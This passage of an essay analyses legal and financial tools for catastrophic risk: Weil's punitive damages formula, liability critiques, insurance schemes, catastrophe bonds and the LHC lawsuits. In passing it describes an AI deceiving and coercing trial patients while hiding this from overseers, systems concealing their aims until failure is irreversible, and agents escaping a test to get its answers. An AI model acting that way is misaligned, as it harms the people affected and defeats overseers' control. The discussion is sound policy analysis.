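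Companies also copy each other in backing away from safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels, KQED reported in July. A promise to pause is much harder to keep than a promise to publish a report, because competitors can overtake a company while it waits.

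Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In the same essay he calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside AI companies. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and control the pace of frontier development. If good examples were enough, companies would not need a law to make them slow down. The race to the top probably spreads easy, visible practices well, but Amodei's own proposals suggest that he does not expect it to spread the harder ones.

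## Proposals to make liability reach AI catastrophes

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages in cases over smaller AI accidents, in proportion to the uninsurable risk that the same conduct created. Companies would then pay for the harm they risked as well as the harm they caused. A risk is "uninsurable" in this sense if no court could make the company pay for the harm afterwards, because everyone is dead, the courts have stopped working, or the damages exceed what the company and its insurers can pay.

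Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so they would ordinarily recover $10 million in total. But suppose the court also finds that using this system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive another $20 million, which is 200 times the ordinary compensation.

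The argument is that the developer got lucky, because a system willing to deceive patients might have hidden its behaviour until it could do something worse, and the developer had no good reason to be sure it wouldn't.

### How the formula divides the bill

Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each victim's share of the punitive damages is

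S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm from the company's conduct, calculated as the probability of the catastrophe times its cost. CP is the victim's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the company should have expected to cause. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

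The elasticity is 1 if measures that halve the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. Suppose a medical model could cause two kinds of accident, with the same expected compensation for each. It might deceive patients, with an elasticity of 1, because preventing deception would also remove much of the larger danger. Or it might get a dose wrong, with an elasticity of 0.2, because the developer can fix that by giving the model a calculator, which would do little about the larger danger. The average elasticity is 0.6, so the deception cases would account for 83% of N and the dosage cases for 17%.

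However, the elasticities only determine how N is divided among victims. If the model's only accidents were wrong doses, EP and EA would be equal and those cases would account for all of N. The developer could then avoid paying any of it by adding the calculator, without reducing the larger danger.

Weil hopes that safety tests can be used to estimate N. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it, and another the chance that a capable system would take it. Multiplying the two chances by the harm, then adding the results for all the routes, gives a minimum for N, since some routes may be untested. The jury has to use what a reasonable developer would have estimated before release, so it can't raise N merely because an accident has since happened.

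### How likely the smaller accident has to be

Suppose a company's conduct creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, for an expected harm of $100 million. For the company to expect to pay that much through damages for a related smaller accident with a 1% chance of happening, those damages would have to be $10 billion, because 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. If the smaller accident has a 0.01% chance, the damages would need to be $1 trillion, which no one could collect.

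The table applies this to a company that could pay at most $100 billion, ignoring ordinary compensation.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Damages needed | Damages the company could pay | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10bn | $10bn | $100m |
| 0.1% | $100bn | $100bn | $100m |
| 0.01% | $1tn | $100bn | $10m |
| 0.001% | $10tn | $100bn | $1m |

Without Weil's damages, this company expects to lose only $1 million from the catastrophe, because it has a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $100 billion. The damages therefore make the company's incentive about 100 times stronger if near misses are fairly likely, but do very little if near misses are as rare as the catastrophe. In general, a company with assets A faces the full cost only if the probability of the smaller accident is at least N divided by A.

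In his clinical trial example, Weil leaves out a step in this calculation. He shares $2 billion among the patients without dividing by the chance that the trial would go wrong. If that chance was 10%, the company could have expected to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, and the court would need to award $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk. The formula gives this result if CT is the harm the company should have expected beforehand. But Weil suggests calculating CT from the harm the system actually did, which reintroduces the error.

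Charging companies for the risk of extinction is much harder. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they evaluate regulations, as the host points out in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Courts tend to use lower figures. At $10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion. If a company could be charged for that risk only after a related accident that had a 1% chance of happening, the damages would have to be $8 trillion. A company that expects to lose everything over a near miss still has a strong reason to avoid one, but liability gives it no reason to care whether the risk of extinction is one in a million or one in a thousand.

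### Whether small accidents come first

The scheme achieves little if a catastrophe happens without a related smaller accident first. Weil accepts this but doubts that it is likely. The scheme would work even if few or no near misses reached court, as long as companies expected that a dangerous system would probably cause a smaller accident first and took care for that reason.

In the AXRP interview, Weil gives several reasons to expect such accidents. A system might have a narrow goal, such as finishing one clinical trial, that it can achieve even if people catch it later. A system might also try to take control of more resources and fail. Even some systems with ambitious long-term goals would act early and get caught, because their developers may retrain them and change those goals if they wait too long.

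Part of this objection applies to any industry. Small accidents may have different causes from large ones, and where they do, the elasticity is low. The door plug that blew out of a Boeing plane in 2024 revealed nothing about MCAS, and a chemical plant can have an excellent record on minor injuries and then explode.

The case for treating AI risk as new is that a capable AI system, unlike a chemical plant, may behave well until its failure is irreversible. If a system behaves well because it is waiting, a clean record is poor evidence of safety. Punishing small misbehaviour could make matters worse if retraining teaches the system to hide its aims instead of abandoning them. Near misses would then become rarer while the risk of catastrophe stayed the same or grew.

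The 2026 break-ins are some evidence for Weil, since agents capable of escaping a test did so long before they could cause a catastrophe. But OpenAI's agents were trying to find the answers to a test and showed no sign of waiting for a better opportunity, so catching them doesn't tell us how many other systems would wait. Weil's best reply is that even if one system never has a near miss, others like it probably will, because developers train many similar models and some will be less patient or less capable than the one that eventually causes a catastrophe.

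Given that reply, it is unlikely that every dangerous system would stay hidden. But the reply is much less convincing for a single system far more capable than its predecessors, and Weil agrees that other policies would have to deal with any catastrophe that comes without earlier near misses. The novelty claim is therefore a good reason not to rely on liability alone, though it doesn't justify expecting no warnings.

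Weil worries that a developer could also remove the warnings, by preventing the smaller accidents that lead to lawsuits without solving the underlying problem. The formula is supposed to stop this, because halving the chance of a smaller accident doubles the damages for each one and leaves the expected bill unchanged. In the table, this works for accident probabilities between 1% and 0.1%. Below that, the company can't pay the higher damages in full, so making smaller accidents rarer saves it money. Cutting their probability from 0.1% to 0.01% would save the company $90 million in expected damages, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely.

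### Asking a jury for the probability

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts to improvise their estimates of catastrophic AI risks, with widely varying results. This would leave companies so confused about what to fix that they might prefer to spend money on lawyers instead of fixes.

Weil replies that every policy on AI risk needs at least an implicit estimate of that risk. A regulator has to decide how strict to be before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can study a system that has already failed and hear experts from both sides. Juries don't need to be accurate, as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction, because companies respond to the damages they expect on average.

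This averaging fails when a large award would bankrupt the company. Suppose nine juries in ten would award $1 billion and the tenth would award $91 billion. The average is the correct $10 billion. But a company with only $50 billion couldn't pay the larger award in full, so it would expect to pay $5.9 billion.

The errors could easily be that large. If AI experts disagreed about the catastrophe in the table as much as experts on reactor accidents disagreed in 1957, an honest jury could award either $10 billion or $1 million in damages for a smaller accident with a 1% chance.

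The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of ways in which an AI accident resembled a catastrophe. A fixed formula would raise damages steeply for each item that applied. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and thinks many items are matters of degree, but he would welcome a better formula that legislators could write into law.

Legislation is probably necessary because American courts reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should instead make up for the cases in which an injurer escapes liability, but courts did not adopt the idea. Weil doesn't expect courts to accept a more radical version more readily, but a state legislature could change the rule. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance and put part of the punitive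 damages into a fund for AI safety.

A more modest proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable when they cause a catastrophe. Strict liability could help survivors win a case, but by itself it doesn't give a company any more money to pay them.

### Reasons not to look for danger

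Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of the three writers Weil was replying to in 2024, has since raised a different problem. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), he argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models.

When a company tests its product and finds a danger, it creates evidence that the product could have caused a later injury and that the company knew about the danger. Evidence of that knowledge can allow victims to seek punitive damages. But a careful record of testing may also help the company show that it took reasonable care.

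Makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test their products or report hazards. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because the United States has no comparable system for it, and because so much of the expertise is inside the AI companies. Outsiders may be unable to find dangers that the companies don't look for.

Liability can also affect how a developer releases a model. If hackers use a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may have logs of what they did. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, victims may never be able to prove which model the hackers used. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to choose the release that makes misuse harder to trace, even if it is more dangerous.

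The damages Weil proposes would make it much more expensive for developers to disclose incidents. If each of the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 had carried $10 billion in damages, disclosing them would have exposed the company to claims for $30 billion. Weil's proposal partly addresses this problem, because N includes risks that the developer should have known about, and experts could test the model after an accident. But a court can only order those tests if somebody finds out about the accident.

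On the other hand, the damages Weil proposes would make victims much more willing to sue. Hugging Face was unwilling to go to court over a modest loss, but it might well have sued over a claim worth billions.

Ramakrishnan also thinks liability can make a company in trouble more reckless. Suppose a developer has caused a disaster and expects a judgment it can't pay. Until the trial ends, it has little to lose from another gamble, so it might rush out a risky new model, hoping to earn enough to survive. Weil's scheme could put more companies in that position by adding billions to a claim over a smaller accident.

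The two also disagree about negligence. Weil thinks a negligence claim may fail when nobody knows how to make a model safe, because the victim can't point to a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that told a jury it could not have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour might only make the jury angrier.

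Ramakrishnan adds that a negligence rule lets a company's lawyers tell managers that better testing might save the company in court after a disaster.

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that might reduce developers' incentive to stay ignorant of harms. A developer that failed to look for a harm, disclose it or hire independent evaluators would pay extra damages. After a catastrophe, a developer's directors could be personally liable if they had not hired evaluators, or if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used.

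But Ramakrishnan doubts that any version of liability can solve the problem, and wants rules that apply before an accident. Developers would have a legal duty to investigate and reduce the risks of their models, and officials or independent experts would have the power to check that they did. A company gains much less by avoiding a test that the law requires.

Weil doesn't object to such rules as long as they don't replace lawsuits, but doubts that officials know how to make a model safe. This doubt is a stronger argument against telling developers how to build their models than against requiring them to test what the models can do, because officials can require a test without knowing how to fix the problems it reveals.

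### Three other ways to pay

Three other proposals would not rely on a lawsuit over a smaller accident.

| Proposal | Who pays | When | Who estimates the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government insurer | The developer, through a fee | Before each training run | Experts in a regular survey, including developers |
| Shared residual liability | The company responsible, then its competitors | After a catastrophe | Legislators or officials, through a formula that sets each company's share |
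| Catastrophe bonds | The developer, through yearly payments, and investors if disaster strikes | Every year, and after a defined event | Investors, with the help of a safety index |

### A government insurer

Trout proposes that the government insure developers against losses too large for any private insurer, and require anyone training a model above a certain size to join the program. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. For the 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, a fair fee would be $100 million, which the developer would pay whether or not anything went wrong.

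The fee avoids the weakness of Weil's scheme because it needs no near miss and no lawsuit. Trout admits that a government couldn't pay anyone after human extinction either. But the developer would already have paid the fee, which could still have made it more careful. Of the proposals here, only this one could charge a company the full expected cost of a one-time loss with no smaller accident before it.

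The fee's accuracy depends on the estimate behind it. A government agency would put a value on each kind of disaster, and experts would estimate the probabilities in a survey. Trout proposes paying respondents through the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say, and they earn more for answers that are more common than predicted. If people expected 10% of respondents to put a risk above one in 10,000 but 30% did, everyone who gave that answer would get a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same.

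Developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout could remove this incentive by leaving each developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee, but the developer might then exaggerate the danger of its competitors' models. Trout says the method needs more testing. It is also designed to reward honesty, but even developers who answer honestly would be guessing about an unprecedented disaster.

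Some honest guesses about extinction risk would produce fees too large to pay. At $10 million per life, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to the cost of a training run. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%. That figure covers AI as a whole, but if even a tiny part of the risk came from one training run, the fee would amount to a ban. The government would have to accept the ban or put a much lower price on extinction.

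The fee also has to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The American government used to charge nuclear operators for a similar guarantee based on each plant's maximum power, which gave them no reason to run it more safely. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. This fee could have the same flaw unless the survey also picked up differences between developers. Weil similarly argues against a simple tax on AI because two models of the same size can pose very different risks, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage.

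Trout proposes spending some of the fees on safety research through a matching scheme that favours projects with many backers. Under the standard version, a project that gets $4 million from one developer receives no public money. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million. This should favour research that helps the whole industry, which no single company has much reason to pay for.

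Getting such a programme through a legislature may be the hardest part. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares several ways of covering AI losses that strike many policyholders at once. It finds that a government backstop like the one for terrorism has the most capacity for extreme losses but the weakest political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

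### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman proposes that if a frontier AI company caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, its competitors would have to cover the remaining damages. The idea comes from state guaranty funds in the United States, through which insurers pay the customers of a failed competitor. Companies that posed more risk would pay a larger share, according to a formula that might include computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

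Suppose five companies could each pay $200 billion, and one of them causes a $10 trillion loss. Victims would receive $1 trillion instead of $200 billion. But the company responsible would lose $200 billion either way, so the scheme wouldn't give it any more reason to be careful. If each company had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing such a loss, its expected payments would be $2 million for its own catastrophe, as before, plus $8 million for those of its four competitors.

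Any improvement in safety would therefore have to come from companies putting pressure on each other. Friedman hopes they would share safety tools, agree to outside audits and set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. Sharing tools seems the most plausible, because a company could help its competitors without seeing their secrets. Monitoring competitors would be much harder. If contributions to the insurer were based on size and revenue, a large, careful company could pay more than a small, reckless one.

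Friedman would normally make the responsible company spend everything it has before the others pay, which limits moral hazard. There might be exceptions for a company close to a safety breakthrough, to keep it from failing or being taken over by someone worse, but every frontier AI company would probably claim to qualify.

Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also depends on a court first finding somebody liable. It adds money only after a catastrophe that leaves courts and other AI companies in working order.

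### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a high yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined AI disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damages.

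Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year, and would want a further four to six times that for taking on a risk nobody understands well. The coupon would be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the money they put in. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is only 0.05% of a $10 trillion loss.

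Large amounts of cover from bonds are expensive because, unlike with ordinary insurance, someone has to put up all the money in advance. A bond covering $10 trillion would need $10 trillion held in safe assets. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warns that bonds can't replace safety standards, audits or judging each client.

Deciding when the bond pays out is also difficult. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a set amount of computing power, would allow a quick payment, but the event could happen without a disaster, or a disaster without the event. Investors could instead pay when AI losses across the industry passed a threshold. That would avoid arguments about who was responsible, but it would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

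Reti and Weil propose adjusting each developer's coupon based on an independent index of its safety practices. This could be useful if it led developers to accept audits and publish more about their risks, but the direct incentive would be small. If a terrible rating doubled a company's payment, the company would pay another $10 million a year, which is trivial for one as rich as Anthropic.

Demand for the bonds might help people judge the risk. Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy them at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they didn't understand the terms, or because an AI disaster would hurt their other investments too. And bond prices, like share prices, could never show much about the risk of extinction.

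## The collider lawsuits: risks that leave no one to sue

A court can also forbid a dangerous activity instead of making someone pay for the harm it causes. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together. They feared it could destroy the Earth.

### Two men against a particle accelerator

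Sancho and Wagner described three ways this could happen, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). The collider might produce a strangelet, a clump of exotic matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself; a tiny black hole that swallows the planet; or a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that could start another runaway reaction. Opponents had made largely the same claims about an older American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode*.

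The LHC belongs to CERN, a European laboratory, so the two men needed a link to American law. They relied on a statute that requires an environmental study before any "major federal action". The United States had paid $531 million towards the collider, less than 10% of its construction cost, and had no vote at CERN. In September 2008 Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that this contribution was not a major federal action and dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate over the collider's risks concerned more people than physicists, but she did not decide who was right.

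Wagner appealed. By the time the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the collider was already running. The judges held that Wagner had no standing (the right to sue), because a plaintiff must show a credible threat of harm and he had only a "speculative fear". They added that winning wouldn't have helped him. CERN was not a party to the case, so it could have ignored the result.

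Opponents did no better in Europe. A Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty gives CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt, in a short email that gave no reasons. In Germany, an opponent tried to make the government use its seat at CERN to block full-power operation, lost, and took the case to the constitutional court.

### Why only an order beforehand could help

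In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Johnson (2009) writes up the dispute as if it had gone to trial. He observes that the law would let people sue CERN for damages if it destroyed the planet, but that no one would be left to do so. American tort law also generally awards nothing for death itself, only for the losses of bereaved relatives or the pain the victim felt before dying. If everyone died instantly, even a court that survived would have very little to award.

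That leaves an injunction, a court order to stop the activity. Courts rarely issue one just because an activity is careless, since the injury may never happen and safety regulators usually deal with the danger first. But Johnson finds some exceptions. In a Kentucky case from the 1940s, a railway asked for an order to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up a mine, because it feared the mountainside might slide onto the track. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would kill someone only if a train was passing. The appeals court reversed the decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

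Taken literally, that principle would stop almost everything. Judges have to decide which fears to take seriously, but very few can check the physics of black holes. Johnson warns that if courts always turn such cases away, scientists become the only judges of risks they impose on everyone else, while if courts always grant the order, anyone with a sufficiently baffling theory can shut down a laboratory.

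Johnson proposes that judges examine the scientists instead of the science. They would ask how new the underlying theory is, how error-prone the calculations are, whether the group discourages dissent, and who stands to gain. CERN did badly on the last question because both of the main papers on the danger from black holes came entirely from authors with ties to CERN, and the LHC was most of the laboratory's work. Johnson thinks a drug company that assessed its own product this way would cause a scandal. He still considers the odds of disaster very slim and takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the LHC.

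This approach would transfer easily to AI, where companies also do much of their own safety testing. It has a serious weakness, though, because it can show only that a safety assessment is untrustworthy, not that the activity is dangerous, and almost any large project would fail some part of it.

### How small is small enough?

Before RHIC opened, two groups of physicists tried to put an upper limit on the risk from strangelets. They pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or an unusual number of stars. One group concluded that the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million. The other calculated several limits and wrote that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

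The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion. A 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and a 1-in-10,000 chance means 600,000. Kent doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. (Johnson quotes the second limit as 1 in 5,000, a mistake in Kent's original article that Kent corrected in 2015 after Johnson asked about it.)

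These figures are upper limits, so the true risk could be zero, and Kent agrees that the theoretical arguments against strangelets are good. He objects that the physicists presented the limits as reassuring enough on their own. The head of one group called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the population. The other group withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent criticised them, and it also tightened its limits tenfold. By then, as Kent understands it, the American government had already approved the experiment, based partly on the first version.

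Kent guesses at how good physicists came to call 1 in 10,000 comfortable. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would have been practically zero (e^−10,000), so its survival looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if RHIC had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of making one, cosmic rays would have made about one on the Moon, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance (e^−1) of surviving. Its survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a 1-in-10,000 risk.

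For a better standard, Kent looked at British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly chance of an accident that kills about five people below one in a million. Applying the same limit on expected deaths to an accident that kills 6 billion people gives a maximum yearly chance of about 1 in 10^15. Counting future generations would make the limit ten million times stricter.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven, the laboratory that runs RHIC, preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts any risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent replies that people aren't entitled to add a danger just because a natural one exists. He admits that a fair comparison would also include the benefits of the research, which might justify a higher limit than 1 in 10^15.

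### When the argument itself is wrong

Very small probabilities raise another problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out in one line of algebra. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its reasoning is correct. Suppose that chance is one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of flawed reasoning adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure.

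An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. One of the RHIC safety papers needed around 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

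RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument from cosmic rays. People can only live on planets that have survived, so they would find their own planet intact even if most others had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year. The conclusion held, but experts had not caught the flaw before the experiment began.

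Physicists have sometimes quoted much smaller numbers for the LHC. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a probability of disaster below 10^−40. Even with only a one-in-a-billion chance that his argument was wrong, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10^−18. That is still negligible for most purposes, but 10^22 times larger than the number he gave.

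The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. The main LHC safety paper, by Mangano and Steven Giddings, gave three arguments. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case those produced by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million. The arguments share some physics, so their errors aren't fully independent.

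Ord and colleagues still thought that the safety report alone did not justify switching on the LHC. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a serious flaw in the report was only 1 in 10,000. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued that it was. The weak point in this reasoning is that nobody had argued for a higher figure either, and most flawed safety proofs are about things that are safe.

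The formula makes Kent's standard almost impossible to meet. If an argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, it can meet a limit of 1 in 10^15 only if the chance of disaster would be less than one in a trillion even if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues deny that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. But that answer doesn't work once someone has described a plausible way for an experiment to go wrong.

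### Putting a price on everyone

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, calculated whether RHIC's benefits outweighed its costs. As Johnson recounts, Posner valued each of 6 billion lives at $50,000 and doubled the total to account for future generations. That put the loss from extinction at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting. He assumed a 1-in-a-million chance of disaster over ten years, which gave an expected loss of $500 million. The research benefits of $2.1 billion exceeded the costs of $1.7 billion by only $400 million, so RHIC had a net loss of $100 million.

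Johnson then changed the inputs.

| Assumptions | Loss from extinction | Expected loss | Net benefit of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's | $500tn | $0.5bn | −$0.1bn |
| $35,000 per life, slightly more useful research | $180tn | $0.18bn | +$1.1bn |
| $5m per life, no future generations | $30,000tn | $30bn | −$29.6bn |

The last row uses Posner's figures for the costs and benefits of the research. Posner valued each life at $50,000 instead of the more usual $5 million because he thought people ask for disproportionately little money to accept a very small risk. Johnson objects that a death is just as bad even if it was unlikely.

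Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis is of little use here, which seems too harsh. If each life is valued at $5 million, RHIC's net research benefit of $0.4 billion would justify a risk of up to about 1 in 75 million. That standard is demanding but meaningful, and the 1-in-50-million limit that physicists called safe is slightly too high to meet it.

The calculation does break down if extinction counts as infinitely bad. Any risk above zero, even one in a trillion, then carries infinite expected harm. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman published a more careful version of this problem in work on climate change and called it the dismal theorem. He asked how much people should give up now to have slightly more in an uncertain future, and found conditions under which the answer has no limit.

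The theorem requires that an extra dollar become more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing, and that the probability of outcomes fall slowly as they get worse (a "fat tail"). As a simplified example, suppose that an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, and that each tenfold fall in income is a tenth as likely as the one before.

| Future income | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Probability × value |
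|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| A hundredth | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| A thousandth | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each row adds ten times as much as the one above, so the total grows without limit and the least likely outcomes dominate it. If each tenfold fall were 1,000 times less likely than the last, each row would add less than the one above and the total would be finite.

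William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that both assumptions hold only in special cases. People don't give up everything they own to avoid tiny risks of death, so they evidently don't treat death as an infinite loss. Robert Pindyck showed that the infinity disappears if there is a limit to how much an extra dollar can be worth, and that fat tails then don't necessarily justify more spending than thin ones. Weitzman accepted that there must be a limit, but thought the answer would depend heavily on where it was, which nobody knows how to measure.

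The critics are right that the theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending on every conceivable catastrophe. An infinite loss would also be useless for setting a fee or damages, since everyone whose activity carried any risk would owe the same infinite sum. But Weitzman's practical worry remains. Two reasonable people can put prices on extinction that differ by a factor of a thousand, and no later event will show which was closer.

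### No second attempt

Bostrom (2002) argues more generally in *Existential Risks* that the usual ways of managing danger fail for existential risks, which he defines as those that could wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to deal with car crashes, epidemics and industrial accidents by living through many of them. Nobody can learn that way from extinction, so precautions have to work before the first disaster.

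Bostrom dates the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic bomb test in 1945, because some scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not. According to Kent, the physicist Arthur Compton later reportedly said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, suspected that Compton had made up the number. For 80 years, then, people have been deciding whether to risk a one-shot loss without a market price, an insurer or a court to guide them.

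Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on Earth for years, but many faults can't be repaired after launch, and a probe that loses contact can't receive a correction. Likewise, he argues, developers can experiment freely on weak AI systems, but their methods have to work the first time a system is powerful enough to kill everyone.

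Several AI researchers think this understates how much people can learn beforehand. In comments quoted in the discussion of the post, Paul Christiano expects experiments with weaker systems to teach developers a lot, and Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it. Joe Carlsmith adds that people can learn from any failure that doesn't kill them. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied this and doubts only whether developers will learn enough.

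The disagreement is therefore about how well lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. The comparison with space probes can't resolve this, since some probes work the first time. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) also considers central parts of the book's argument unresolved.

Collider physicists had a substitute for trial and error, because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions billions of times. AI developers have no such record, since nobody has observed what happens to a planet after someone builds a superhuman AI.

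### What shareholders lose when everyone dies

Suppose a company worth $2 trillion can choose between two projects. One has a 1% chance of bankrupting the company, and the other has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

| | 1% chance of bankruptcy | 1% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in the company's value | $20bn | $20bn |
| Expected deaths | 0 | 82 million |
| Value of those lives at $10m each | $0 | $820tn |

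If managers care only about the share price, they should treat the two projects as equally bad. This is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, since the harm is 41,000 times what the company is worth.

A catastrophe that left no one to sue would also kill shareholders, managers and engineers, so they have a reason to avoid it. LHC supporters made the same point about physicists, who love their children as much as anyone. This is good reason to think nobody would knowingly run a machine that was likely to destroy the world. Johnson answers that the dispute was instead about whether physicists would accept a somewhat higher risk than everyone else, and they might well, since they stood to gain most from the experiment.

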